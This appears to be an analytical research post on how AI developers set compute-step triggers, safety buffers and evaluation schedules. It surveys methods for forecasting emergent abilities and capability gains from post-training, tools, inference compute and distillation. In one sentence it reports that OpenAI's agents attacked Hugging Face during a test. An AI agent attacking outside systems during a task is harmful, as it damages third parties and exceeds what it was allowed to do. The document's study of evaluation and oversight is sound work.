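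If the tasks are equally hard, a model with about a 7% chance of success on each try passes half of them. Suppose also that danger begins at 50%, an arbitrary but convenient threshold.

| Growth in the odds per doubling of compute | Success after a 4x step from 1% | Success after a 4x step from just under the 7% alarm | Compute needed to go from 7% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 2% | 14% | 90x |
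| 2.8x (GPT-3's three-digit addition) | 7% | 36% | 5.9x |
| 10x | 50% | 88% | 2.2x |

With these assumptions, a 6x buffer is just about enough for an ability that grows as fast as GPT-3's addition did, and far more than enough for a gentler curve. On the steepest curve, the buffer offers no protection, because a model can be just short of the alarm at one test and far beyond the danger level at the next. A shorter interval would help, since a model that starts at 1% on that curve reaches 9% after a 2x step, 50% after 4x and 80% after 6x. The choice between the three companies' multiples could therefore matter a great deal.

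The calculation assumes that a model's chance of success on each task rises gradually. METR's repeated runs suggest that models tend to be either reliably able or reliably unable to do a particular task, in which case ten tries reveal little more than one. Early warning then depends on choosing tasks that a model should master before it reaches full autonomy. Anthropic intended its tasks to be simpler precursors of this kind, which works if people know what the precursors are.

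### What became of the numbers

Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer after about a year. Its October 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* instead relied on informal forecasts of how further training and better techniques might change test results before the next round. The policy kept a 4x increase in effective compute as a trigger for full testing but lengthened the alternative trigger from three months to six.

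Anthropic later explained both changes in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It said the three-month schedule had forced its teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones, and that the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about how large the buffer should be. The second explanation amounts to admitting that the company didn't know how steeply capabilities rose with compute. The 6x figure had offered a definite guarantee only if someone could identify the amount of compute at which models became dangerous.

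In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a reader of the 2024 policy called the new arrangement "slightly worse" because of the buffer in the old rules. If a released model turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, the buffer meant that Anthropic would usually not have to withdraw it.

A footnote to the 2024 policy may be the closest any of these companies came to capping the compute step. If a model was just below a dangerous threshold, the official responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the default 4x until stronger safeguards were ready. The limit was optional and temporary, and it applied only to the company's own next round of training.

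The 4x trigger had gone by the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, which followed a complete rewrite that February.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | 4x effective compute | 4x effective compute | None |
| Time trigger | 3 months | 6 months of accumulated improvements | A risk report every 3 to 6 months |
| Margin | 6x buffer | Informal forecasts | Case-by-case argument about risk |

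Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks of all its models together, plus a separate analysis whenever it releases one that is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed. It doesn't define that phrase numerically or explain in its changelog why it removed the 4x trigger. It says it stopped specifying safeguards for future levels in advance because it found fixed lists too rigid, and that it prefers to ask what argument a developer should have to make for safety.

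The July 2026 policy still uses effective compute, but to measure the whole field's rate of progress. In its example, effective compute normally grows 9x a year, with 3x from more compute multiplied by 3x from better algorithms. Doubling the rate of progress would mean 81x growth a year, or two years' growth in one. If that doubling plausibly came from automated research, it would count as crossing one of the company's most serious thresholds.

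A schedule based only on time allows the largest capability gains between reports when progress is fastest. At 9x a year, effective compute grows 3x in the six months between reports, which is less than the old trigger. At 81x a year it grows 9x, which is more than one and a half of the old intervals. The separate analyses could fill the gap if the company recognises when a model is significantly more capable.

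OpenAI's 2x figure does not seem to have lasted either. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, doesn't go into the details of the capability tests, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI describes using scalable evaluations and checking that they measure the right things. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on specific legal compute thresholds and will continue to evolve. I have found no stated reason for abandoning the 2x interval.

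By April 2025, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind were describing the company's approach in terms of test scores. The company sets an ability level at which misuse could do severe harm, matches it to a test score, and forecasts when a model will reach that score to decide when to prepare safeguards. These forecasts replace the fixed multiple of compute used before.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also loosened their commitments about what to do after an alarm, which makes early warnings less useful. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now argues that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stops while others carry on. It promises to delay a highly capable model only if it clearly leads its competitors, or if all competitors with such models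 have strong safeguards that it does not yet match. OpenAI has similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it says it would still keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

### When nobody can foresee the step

Some jumps can't be forecast, for instance when chance decides which training run learns a skill. Testing during training still helps in those cases because it examines the model itself. Suppose a company plans a model with 16 times the effective compute of the last one it tested. The run reaches 4x after using a quarter of its compute. A test at that point can reveal a jump before the company uses the remaining compute and before any outsider has access, though it can't make the jump smaller.

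A partly trained model is hard to judge. Anthropic warned that it may not yet have had the fine-tuning that brings out its abilities, and that performance may not rise steadily during a run. To compensate, the company planned to do some of that fine-tuning early. Even then, testers find only what they look for. OpenAI's first framework included a category for unknown dangers. According to the critical review *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the second version dropped this category and left the company to revise the framework once new dangers became known.

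Releasing a model in stages covers part of this gap. A company can first give access to vetted users, watch what they manage to do, and expand access if nothing alarming turns up. This limits the damage from an ability that testers missed, whether or not the jump was predictable. It does not prevent harm that arises inside the company, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Because releasing a model and merely possessing it carry different dangers, Anthropic's 2023 policy had separate safeguards for each.

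Tests at fixed times catch changes that a compute trigger would miss. Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning can improve a model long after its main training, and in 2024 Anthropic counted these gains in months because it had no way to measure them in compute. Some gains come from outside the company. Shah and colleagues worry that outsiders will discover a technique that greatly strengthens models already in use, since millions of people could then acquire an ability that nobody has tested for safety. At the historical growth rates given earlier, effective compute rises about 10x a year, so a company would pass a 4x interval only about every seven months. Testing every three months would give it two chances to notice such a change before the compute trigger required a test.

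## 2023 to 2026: attempts to predict abilities before training

Anthropic gave up its safety buffer because it could not say how large the buffer needed to be. A developer that could forecast its next model's test scores could choose an increase in compute whose results it was ready for, and take a smaller step where the forecast showed a steep rise. Since 2023, several research teams have tried to make such forecasts, mostly with small models and for abilities that larger models already had, so that they could check their predictions.

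The difficulty of predicting an ability depends on how well existing models do on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues write in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that forecasts can be very accurate once models have begun to improve on a task, although Owen's extrapolations, which they cite, sometimes missed by a wide margin. If every existing model scores zero or no better than chance, researchers have no trend to extrapolate.

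### Successes too rare for an ordinary test

A model that scores zero on a test may still answer one of the questions correctly once in ten thousand tries. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a method for measuring such small chances. A program repeatedly puts the same question to a model, which chooses its words with some randomness, and checks each answer. The program stops after one or two correct answers, or after 100,000 attempts if none are correct. The success rate is the number of correct answers divided by the number of attempts, so a model that first succeeds on attempt 20,000 has an estimated rate of 0.005%.

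To predict a larger model, the team also needed a formula. Like Schaeffer's team at Stanford, they assumed that the chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances of getting each token right. If the loss on those tokens falls as a power of model size, then

success rate = exp(−*c* × *N*^−α)

where *N* is the number of parameters, and *c* and α are constants that differ between tasks. The quantity *c* × *N*^−α is the model's total loss on the answer. On a chart with logarithmic axes it falls in a straight line as models grow, so researchers can draw the line through the small models and extend it.

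In an invented example, two models one 4x step apart succeed 0.01% and 0.5% of the time. Each would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions. Their losses on the answer are 9.2 and 5.3, so the step cut the loss to about 58% of its previous value. If each further step does the same, the next three models will succeed about 5%, 17% and 36% of the time.

Hu's team trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on program code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. They fitted the formula to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict how the largest would perform. They first fitted one curve per test, then one per question, because models improve on easy questions long before hard ones.

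| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs, models trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Writing short programs, models trained on the mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming a film from emoji | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Hu and colleagues highlight their most accurate forecast, which missed the true rate by 0.05%. When they used separate curves to forecast the emoji task, the error was 19%, larger than with a single curve.

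These are good forecasts over a small increase in compute. The team gave each model training text in proportion to its size, so the largest used about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest, which is less than one 4x step. No success rate went above 6%, so the experiment did not test whether the formula holds through the steep middle of a curve, where an ability becomes useful.

The formula mostly failed on another group of tasks, eight from BIG-bench in which the solved examples in the prompt follow a deliberately unnatural rule that the model has to work out. On five of them, success grew faster than the formula allows, and the growth sped up as the models got larger. A developer who extrapolated from small models would have forecast too little progress, which is the more dangerous error. On the other three tasks, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which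 left too few data points to judge the formula. The evidence is rough because the team used only 20 questions per task.

The need for several steps of reasoning does not explain this acceleration. Hu's team proved that if every step follows the formula, progress on the whole task slows down by comparison, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest instead that a network may contain more than one way of solving a task. A method that works badly in small models but improves faster would eventually take over, and the small models' scores would reveal almost nothing about it. A formula with two such methods fitted the curves better, but formulas with more adjustable constants usually do, and the team calls its own check of the idea superficial.

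Repeated sampling also requires an easy way to grade each answer, such as a program that checks whether an attack on a test network succeeded. No program can check whether a plan for a biological weapon would work.

### When every existing model is guessing

PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice exams because a model guessing among four options already succeeds 25% of the time, which hides any small gain. Snell and colleagues found another way to get information from models that are only guessing.

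They started with copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at intervals during its pre-training. They then fine-tuned each copy on examples of the task, using a few hundred examples in some runs and many more in others. Fine-tuned copies began to beat chance at an earlier point in pre-training, when their loss was still higher, and more examples moved that point earlier still. The team described the shift with the formula

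*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

where *D* is the number of examples, *E*(*D*) is the pre-training loss at which the fine-tuned copies start to beat chance, and *k*, α and *C* are fitted constants. Setting *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should start to beat chance without any fine-tuning.

To check the forecasts, the team used 7- and 13-billion-parameter models from the same family, OpenLLaMA, which do beat chance. The four tests were MMLU, the GSM8K word problems, a test of common sense and a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. All four forecasts came within 0.1 of the true loss, the team's standard for success. That standard is fairly loose. Under the 2020 scaling law, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes about 2.8 times the compute, so a forecast could pass and still be about three-quarters of a 4x step too early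 or too late. Several of the forecasts were much closer than the standard required.

The team then removed the more advanced copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. Forecasts worked from models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to beat chance on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on the grammar test and 1.9 times less on common sense. One GSM8K forecast from a later starting point narrowly failed. If each generation could use at most 4 times the compute of the last, developers would get a warning one generation ahead at best. On the grammar and common sense tests, the previous model could be too weak to give any warning, and the developer would have to wait for a partly trained copy of the new one.

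The method predicts where scores begin to climb, but the team did not try to predict accurately how steeply they would climb. A developer would still not know whether its next model will score slightly or far above chance.

The point at which a model starts to beat chance also depends on its training text. Snell's team repeated the MMLU experiment on a second version of the OpenLLaMA models that differed only in training text, and correctly forecast that this version would start to beat chance earlier. A developer that changes its training data therefore needs a new forecast.

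The team also tried a harder case, Meta's Llama 2 models on the programming test APPS, where even the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16% of the problems. They forecast that a Llama 2 model would begin to make progress at around 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no Llama 2 model of that size to check the forecast against.

Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning has this effect. It may speed up a change that more pre-training would have brought, or bring out an ability the model already has. Either way, anyone able to fine-tune a released model could obtain an ability before any sign of it appears in the ordinary scores. The team also expects fine-tuning to help less on tasks that combine many skills, such as the work of AI agents.

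### Why exam scores are harder to predict than loss

A developer can forecast its next model's loss and might hope to predict exam scores from that forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified where this method fails on multiple-choice exams in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The team included all three Stanford researchers who had argued in 2023 that the jumps result from how tests are scored.

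Suppose that a model assigns a 40% probability to the correct answer on a four-option question. If it spreads the remaining 60% evenly, each wrong option gets 20% and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 60% on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The loss on the correct answer is 0.92 in both cases, so that loss alone doesn't determine whether the model answers correctly.

The team traced each step in converting loss to a score on 12 exams, using five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. For each question, they measured how closely the result tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when they used only the loss on the correct answer, but for only 40% when they compared the correct option with the wrong ones. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further,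 and using the Brier score instead did not restore it.

Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem either. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer, so the effects do not cancel out. For a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The probabilities on correct and wrong options tended to rise together as compute grew, so researchers may be able to fit a separate curve to every option of every question. Schaeffer and colleagues left that for later work.

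Other kinds of test can be irregular too. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Lourie in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. It also relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that two models with the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or design, provided that they learned from the same text. This helps a developer predict a new model's abilities only if an earlier model has reached the same loss, and a new frontier model usually aims for a loss that no model has reached before.

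Forecasting loss also takes more care than the smooth formulas suggest. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters and varied their *hyperparameters*, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 256 combinations, a law fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the loss of models up to eight times larger.

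Forecasts from independent sets of runs agreed near the data but diverged further out, giving very different estimates of the loss that would remain however large the model became. This favours forecasting only one compute step ahead, which stays close to the data. However, the largest model in the experiment was less than a six-hundredth of the size of GPT-3, and the team also found that larger models are much less sensitive to their settings.

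### Predicting a hard test from easy ones

Another approach predicts a model's test scores from its scores on other tests instead of from compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected standard test scores for 77 open models from 21 families. They condensed each model's scores into three numbers, which roughly describe its general ability, reasoning and programming. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict a model's score on another task from these numbers.

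The team fitted the curves to 47 models that used no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and tested them on the 30 that used more. The targets included four tasks from Wei's catalogue of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the arithmetic tasks, the team lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that level because many of the 47 models already had nearly perfect scores. Performance on all four tasks followed smooth curves, and the forecasts were accurate even when the models used to fit them did only slightly better than chance. Forecasts from training compute were much worse, probably because model families differ in how efficiently they use it.

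Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024. In September they compared the forecasts with 20 newer models, including Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and found that the forecasts still held. This is better evidence than most in this field because the team could not have adjusted the formulas to fit the newer models' results.

But the forecast starts from the new model's scores on the standard tests, which nobody has until the model exists, as the team clarified in July 2024. To predict a model's abilities before training, a developer would first have to forecast the three numbers from compute. The most important one rises steadily with compute, but at a different rate in each model family, and most families have only a few model sizes from which to estimate that rate.

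The curves are more useful once a model exists, because results from a few cheap tests can roughly predict the result of a more expensive one. They can also be used to estimate effective compute. The team used test scores alone to calculate how much compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match any given model. An outside inspector could do the same for a company that keeps its training methods secret, unless the test questions had leaked into the training text and inflated the scores.

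Evidence from frontier models is scarce. Ruan's team accurately predicted the overall scores of the strongest models, including GPT-4, on two collections of agent tasks from the scores of weaker models. However, GPT-4 already existed, and an overall score can hide jumps on single tasks. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's abilities from far smaller models, but Snell and colleagues point out that smaller models had already begun to show those abilities. Berti and colleagues note that OpenAI did not disclose its method and acknowledged that some abilities remained unpredictable. No company seems to have published a forecast of a dangerous ability in a frontier model, made before training, that outsiders could later check.

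### A warning during the training run

If chance affects when a model learns a skill, a useful forecast has to track the individual run. Howe (2026) tried this on induction heads in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, using 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seed and were trained on an artificial language. Howe raised an alarm when the first of the two heads involved, which records the previous token, became strong enough. The ability to copy earlier patterns appeared a median of 975 training updates later, about 15% of the run. An alarm based on loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 updates' notice.

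Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new models. For each run, the rule predicted a window of 300 updates in which the ability would appear. The prediction was correct in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs on a new artificial language. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between alarm and ability, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportional rule, which predicted that the ability would appear at about 1.19 times the number of updates completed when the alarm went off. The new rule held in all five runs of a further test at another learning rate.

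To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn the skill, for example by removing all repetition from their training text. The alarm did not go off for these models. But when Howe designed a language in which the first head was useful on its own, the alarm went off in all ten runs where the model could not learn the skill. These false alarms disappeared when the alarm required both the first head and an early improvement in the model's behaviour.

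Howe did this work alone, with one graphics card, on the best-understood ability in the field. He recorded the predictions in his own public repository rather than with an independent body, and says that use on frontier models is not established. Most dangerous abilities have no known precursor to watch, and a company that trains one model per generation has no set of failed runs on which to measure false alarms. The warning is also short, because the ability appears after only about 19% more updates, whereas Anthropic's old buffer was meant to leave room for 6x the compute. A company could use such an alarm to decide when to stop a run and test the model, but not to decide how large the next run should be.

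An alarm that worked without knowledge of the skill would be far more valuable. Howe tested one on grokking, where a model can make progress before its test score improves. At first the alarm seemed to give long warnings. In a repeat test planned in advance, it gave false alarms on runs that never learned the skill, and it turned out to respond largely to changes Howe had made to the training.

### Abilities that nobody has named

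According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international panel of experts, researchers disagree about how unpredictable sudden leaps in ability are. Berti and colleagues report that Ye and colleagues found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable.

The successful forecasts all began with a named ability and a way to score it. They worked best when the developer kept the same training recipe and forecast no more than about one 4x step ahead. Arithmetic, short programs and school-style exams meet these conditions. Some dangerous abilities, such as finding a known type of security hole, could meet them too if a company built an automatic test and measured very low success rates on its current models. Even then, performance on a task that follows the accelerating pattern would exceed the forecast.

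None of these methods can predict an ability that nobody has thought of. Repeated sampling needs a question, fine-tuning needs examples of the task, and Ruan's curves need weaker models' scores on the task. Pachocki described this gap when he said that OpenAI could not tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer could forecast every ability it had listed before choosing how much to increase compute, but for others it would have to rely on broad testing during training and a cautious release.

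## 2024 to 2026: capability gained without more training compute

The successful forecasts all assumed that a developer would keep its training recipe and add compute. Around the end of 2024, the leading companies began to get much of their progress by changing the recipe. Even if every scaling curve is smooth, this is a problem for a limit on how much compute can grow per generation, because the limit restricts only one way of making a new model more capable than the last.

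### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train, a first for the GPT series, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates companies' compute use. Epoch AI warns that the exact figures are uncertain. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to stay on that trend, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

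GPT-5 was nevertheless far more capable. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-4.5 scored 137.2 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. GPT-4.5 had about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4 and gained 11 points in two years. GPT-5 gained another 13 points in under six months, with less training compute than GPT-4.5. The older scores are uncertain by several points, so the two gains should be treated as about equal. The 4x rule would have stopped OpenAI from going straight from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, but it would not have affected GPT-5.

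GPT-4.5 scored on or slightly above the curve that relates test scores to pre-training compute, although many people thought it had fallen short. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, one of several responses to that view, estimates the curve from eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI was unhappy with GPT-4.5 because it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. By then, companies had found cheaper ways to improve their models than adding pre-training compute.

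Until around September 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Researchers then learned how to use much more compute productively in post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance to about a tenth. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million. The estimate is rough because the data are limited and the reduction varies between tests. Epoch thinks that OpenAI, under pressure from rivals, scaled up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model because doing the same with a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time and too many experiments.

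In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. One of them was OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 on Epoch's index, 21 points above GPT-4. The 4x rule would have allowed a developer to make that whole advance in one step.

These figures count only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since OpenAI's spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training runs or serving users. Companies find better methods through these experiments, but the 4x rule does not count the compute they use.

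### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

The new post-training methods teach a model to write long chains of reasoning before it answers. A developer gives a pre-trained model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems, and the model makes many attempts at each. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*. Over time, the model learns to notice its mistakes and try another approach.

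The table shows some of the gains Epoch AI reported in an article with writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. It assumes that OpenAI built o1, an early reasoning model, from GPT-4o, which is likely but not certain.

| Models compared | Test | Before | After | Extra compute, as a share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 48% | 77% | probably under 10% |
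| GPT-4o and o1 | MATH Level 5, hard competition problems | 50% | 95% | probably under 10% |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero, before and after reinforcement learning | AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition | 10% | 71% | about 20% |

These are compute increases of about 1.1x and 1.2x. R1-Zero's odds of a correct answer rose about 22-fold. Even at the rate GPT-3 learned three-digit addition, that gain would have taken about 8x the compute. Part of o1's improvement came from the extra time it spends on each question, but Epoch believes the same additional compute would have achieved almost nothing if OpenAI had used it for more pre-training.

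A 4x limit on total training compute also leaves much room to scale up reinforcement learning while it is a small part of the total. Suppose a developer's last model used 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for post-training. The next may use 404, so if pre-training stays at 100, post-training can increase 304-fold. Epoch estimated that, at the time, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pre-training. If that held over the whole increase, which it might not, this single step would be worth more than five triplings of pre-training.

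Developers can expand post-training without increasing total training compute only while post-training is a small share of the total. They had been increasing post-training compute about tenfold every few months, so it would soon make up much of the total, and further growth would then require more total compute. For this reason, Epoch expected GPT-5 to be an exception in using less compute than GPT-4.5, and expected its successor to use more. In the meantime, a separate limit on post-training would help restrict these gains. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) draft treaty to prevent superintelligence would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP.

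Progress also sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on each of four measures of capability, then tested how well each curve predicted later models. On three measures (Epoch's index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score), a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times faster.

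On the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. Epoch also had only a year of earlier data for comparison. The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so the acceleration may be smaller elsewhere. Because developers adopted reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and larger inference budgets within a few months of each other, the trend lines do not show how much each contributed. But a company that had used data from before 2024 to decide how large a compute step was safe would have underestimated the next models' abilities in the subjects that matter most for hacking.

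### Tools and other additions

Some improvements need little or no further training. A model that can run its code can use the error messages to fix its mistakes, and one that can search the web does not have to rely on what it learned in training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a general model much better at programming by connecting it to outside tools. Epoch AI likewise shows that o3 does considerably better with tools than without, at the same training compute.

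Researchers compare such additions with a larger training run using the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP does as well with an addition as an ordinary model trained with 5 × 10^25, the gain is 5x. Tom Davidson and three colleagues made rough estimates of these gains in 2023, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* summarises as 5x to 30x for most individual methods. A gain of 5x is slightly more than one 4x step, and 30x is nearly two and a half steps.

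Combining several methods usually gives less than the product of their separate gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested this for changes to the pre-training of small models. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7x, but the changes together gave only 7.9x. Nobody seems to have tested this for tools and post-training, so two 5x methods might give 25x together or much less. Such methods could also arrive long after a developer has tested and released the model.

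### Compute at the time of use

A developer or customer can also give a finished model more compute to work with, without increasing its training compute. The model can use this extra compute for one long attempt, exploring and correcting its mistakes, or for many shorter attempts of which only one has to succeed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much this helps with hacking tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the results as time horizons, here the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When the testers raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the time horizon of the best recent models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. In a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

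The compute a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so small token budgets cut off the longest tasks first. Newer models also make better use of a large budget. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A company that tests every generation on the same small budget could therefore see a modest gain in capability where a user with a much bigger budget would see a large one.

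More compute does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, as in coding, hacking and mathematics.

Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at MIRI, used mostly public test data to estimate how much inference compute can replace training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25x, but the two token counts differ by only about 14x. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate that saving 10x in training compute would take 10x to 100x more inference compute. At these rates, using about five to seven times as much inference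 compute could give a developer the equivalent of one extra 4x step in training compute.

Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests fell by a median of 73x a year, though another reasonable calculation gave 27x. At the median rate, after five and a half months a budget seven times as large costs no more than the original did at the start.

On the exam-style tests in this data, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. Ruiloba Portilla therefore thinks that training compute still roughly bounds what a model can do, and that limits on it remain useful. This conclusion is fair for exams, but AISI's results on hacking tasks are less reassuring. Longer attempts help more on hacking tasks than on exam questions, and some models were still improving at more than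 100 million tokens.

### Learning from a stronger model

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns only which token came next. In *distillation*, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to all possible next tokens, so it learns more from each token of text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train.

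Distillation lets a company that is behind advance much faster than the 4x rule is meant to allow. It does not let a leading company surpass its own best model, as Epoch AI points out, because the student model depends on an existing teacher. Suppose a lagging company's last model took 10^24 FLOP, so the rule allows 4 × 10^24 for its next. If it trains that model on the outputs of a rival's model that took 10^26, the result may come close to the rival's. Society already has experience with a model that capable, which makes the step less dangerous, but the company does not, and its safeguards may suit only its much weaker previous model.

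A regulator could count the teacher's compute as part of the student's, but would then have to decide what else to include. Companies increasingly train models on *synthetic data*, text written by other models. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text with GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, though Epoch AI calls this an extreme case. The EU's AI Act counts such compute, and Biden's executive order did not. Neither counted the compute used to train reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, even though OpenAI's researchers partly credited theirs for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had models design practice tasks for Kimi K2, including the tools and marking schemes. This probably took little compute relative to its effect.

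Ord has described a way to combine synthetic data with inference compute. A company lets its model think for a long time about many problems, keeps the best answers, and trains a new model of the same size to produce such answers directly. The new model can then think for a long time about harder problems, and the cycle repeats. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go in a similar way. If this method works for language models, each generation could improve on the last without using more training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence that companies do this but concluded that its preconditions exist, since inference is getting much cheaper and developers are choosing smaller models that are cheaper to run.

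### How fast algorithms improve

Companies also find better designs, settings and training text, so they need less compute each year to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months.

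Other estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers newer models and includes gains from post-training. The table's last column, calculated from the yearly rates, shows how long a company that never increased its training compute would take to gain the equivalent of one 4x step.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute needed per year | Time to gain 4x |
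|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | about 3x | 16 months |
| Amodei's guess in 2025 | Algorithms in general | about 4x | 12 months |
| Later work by Ho and others, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6x | 9 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10x, plausibly 2x to 50x | 7 months, plausibly 4 months to 2 years |
| MIRI | How fast others catch up with a model, 2023 to 2025 | 16x to 60x | 4 to 6 months |

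Amodei's figure comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The estimates vary partly because they measure different things. MIRI measured how soon someone else could match an existing model with less compute. Catching up this way is faster than progress at the front of the field if later models learn from earlier ones. Studies of pre-training alone leave out the gains from reasoning.

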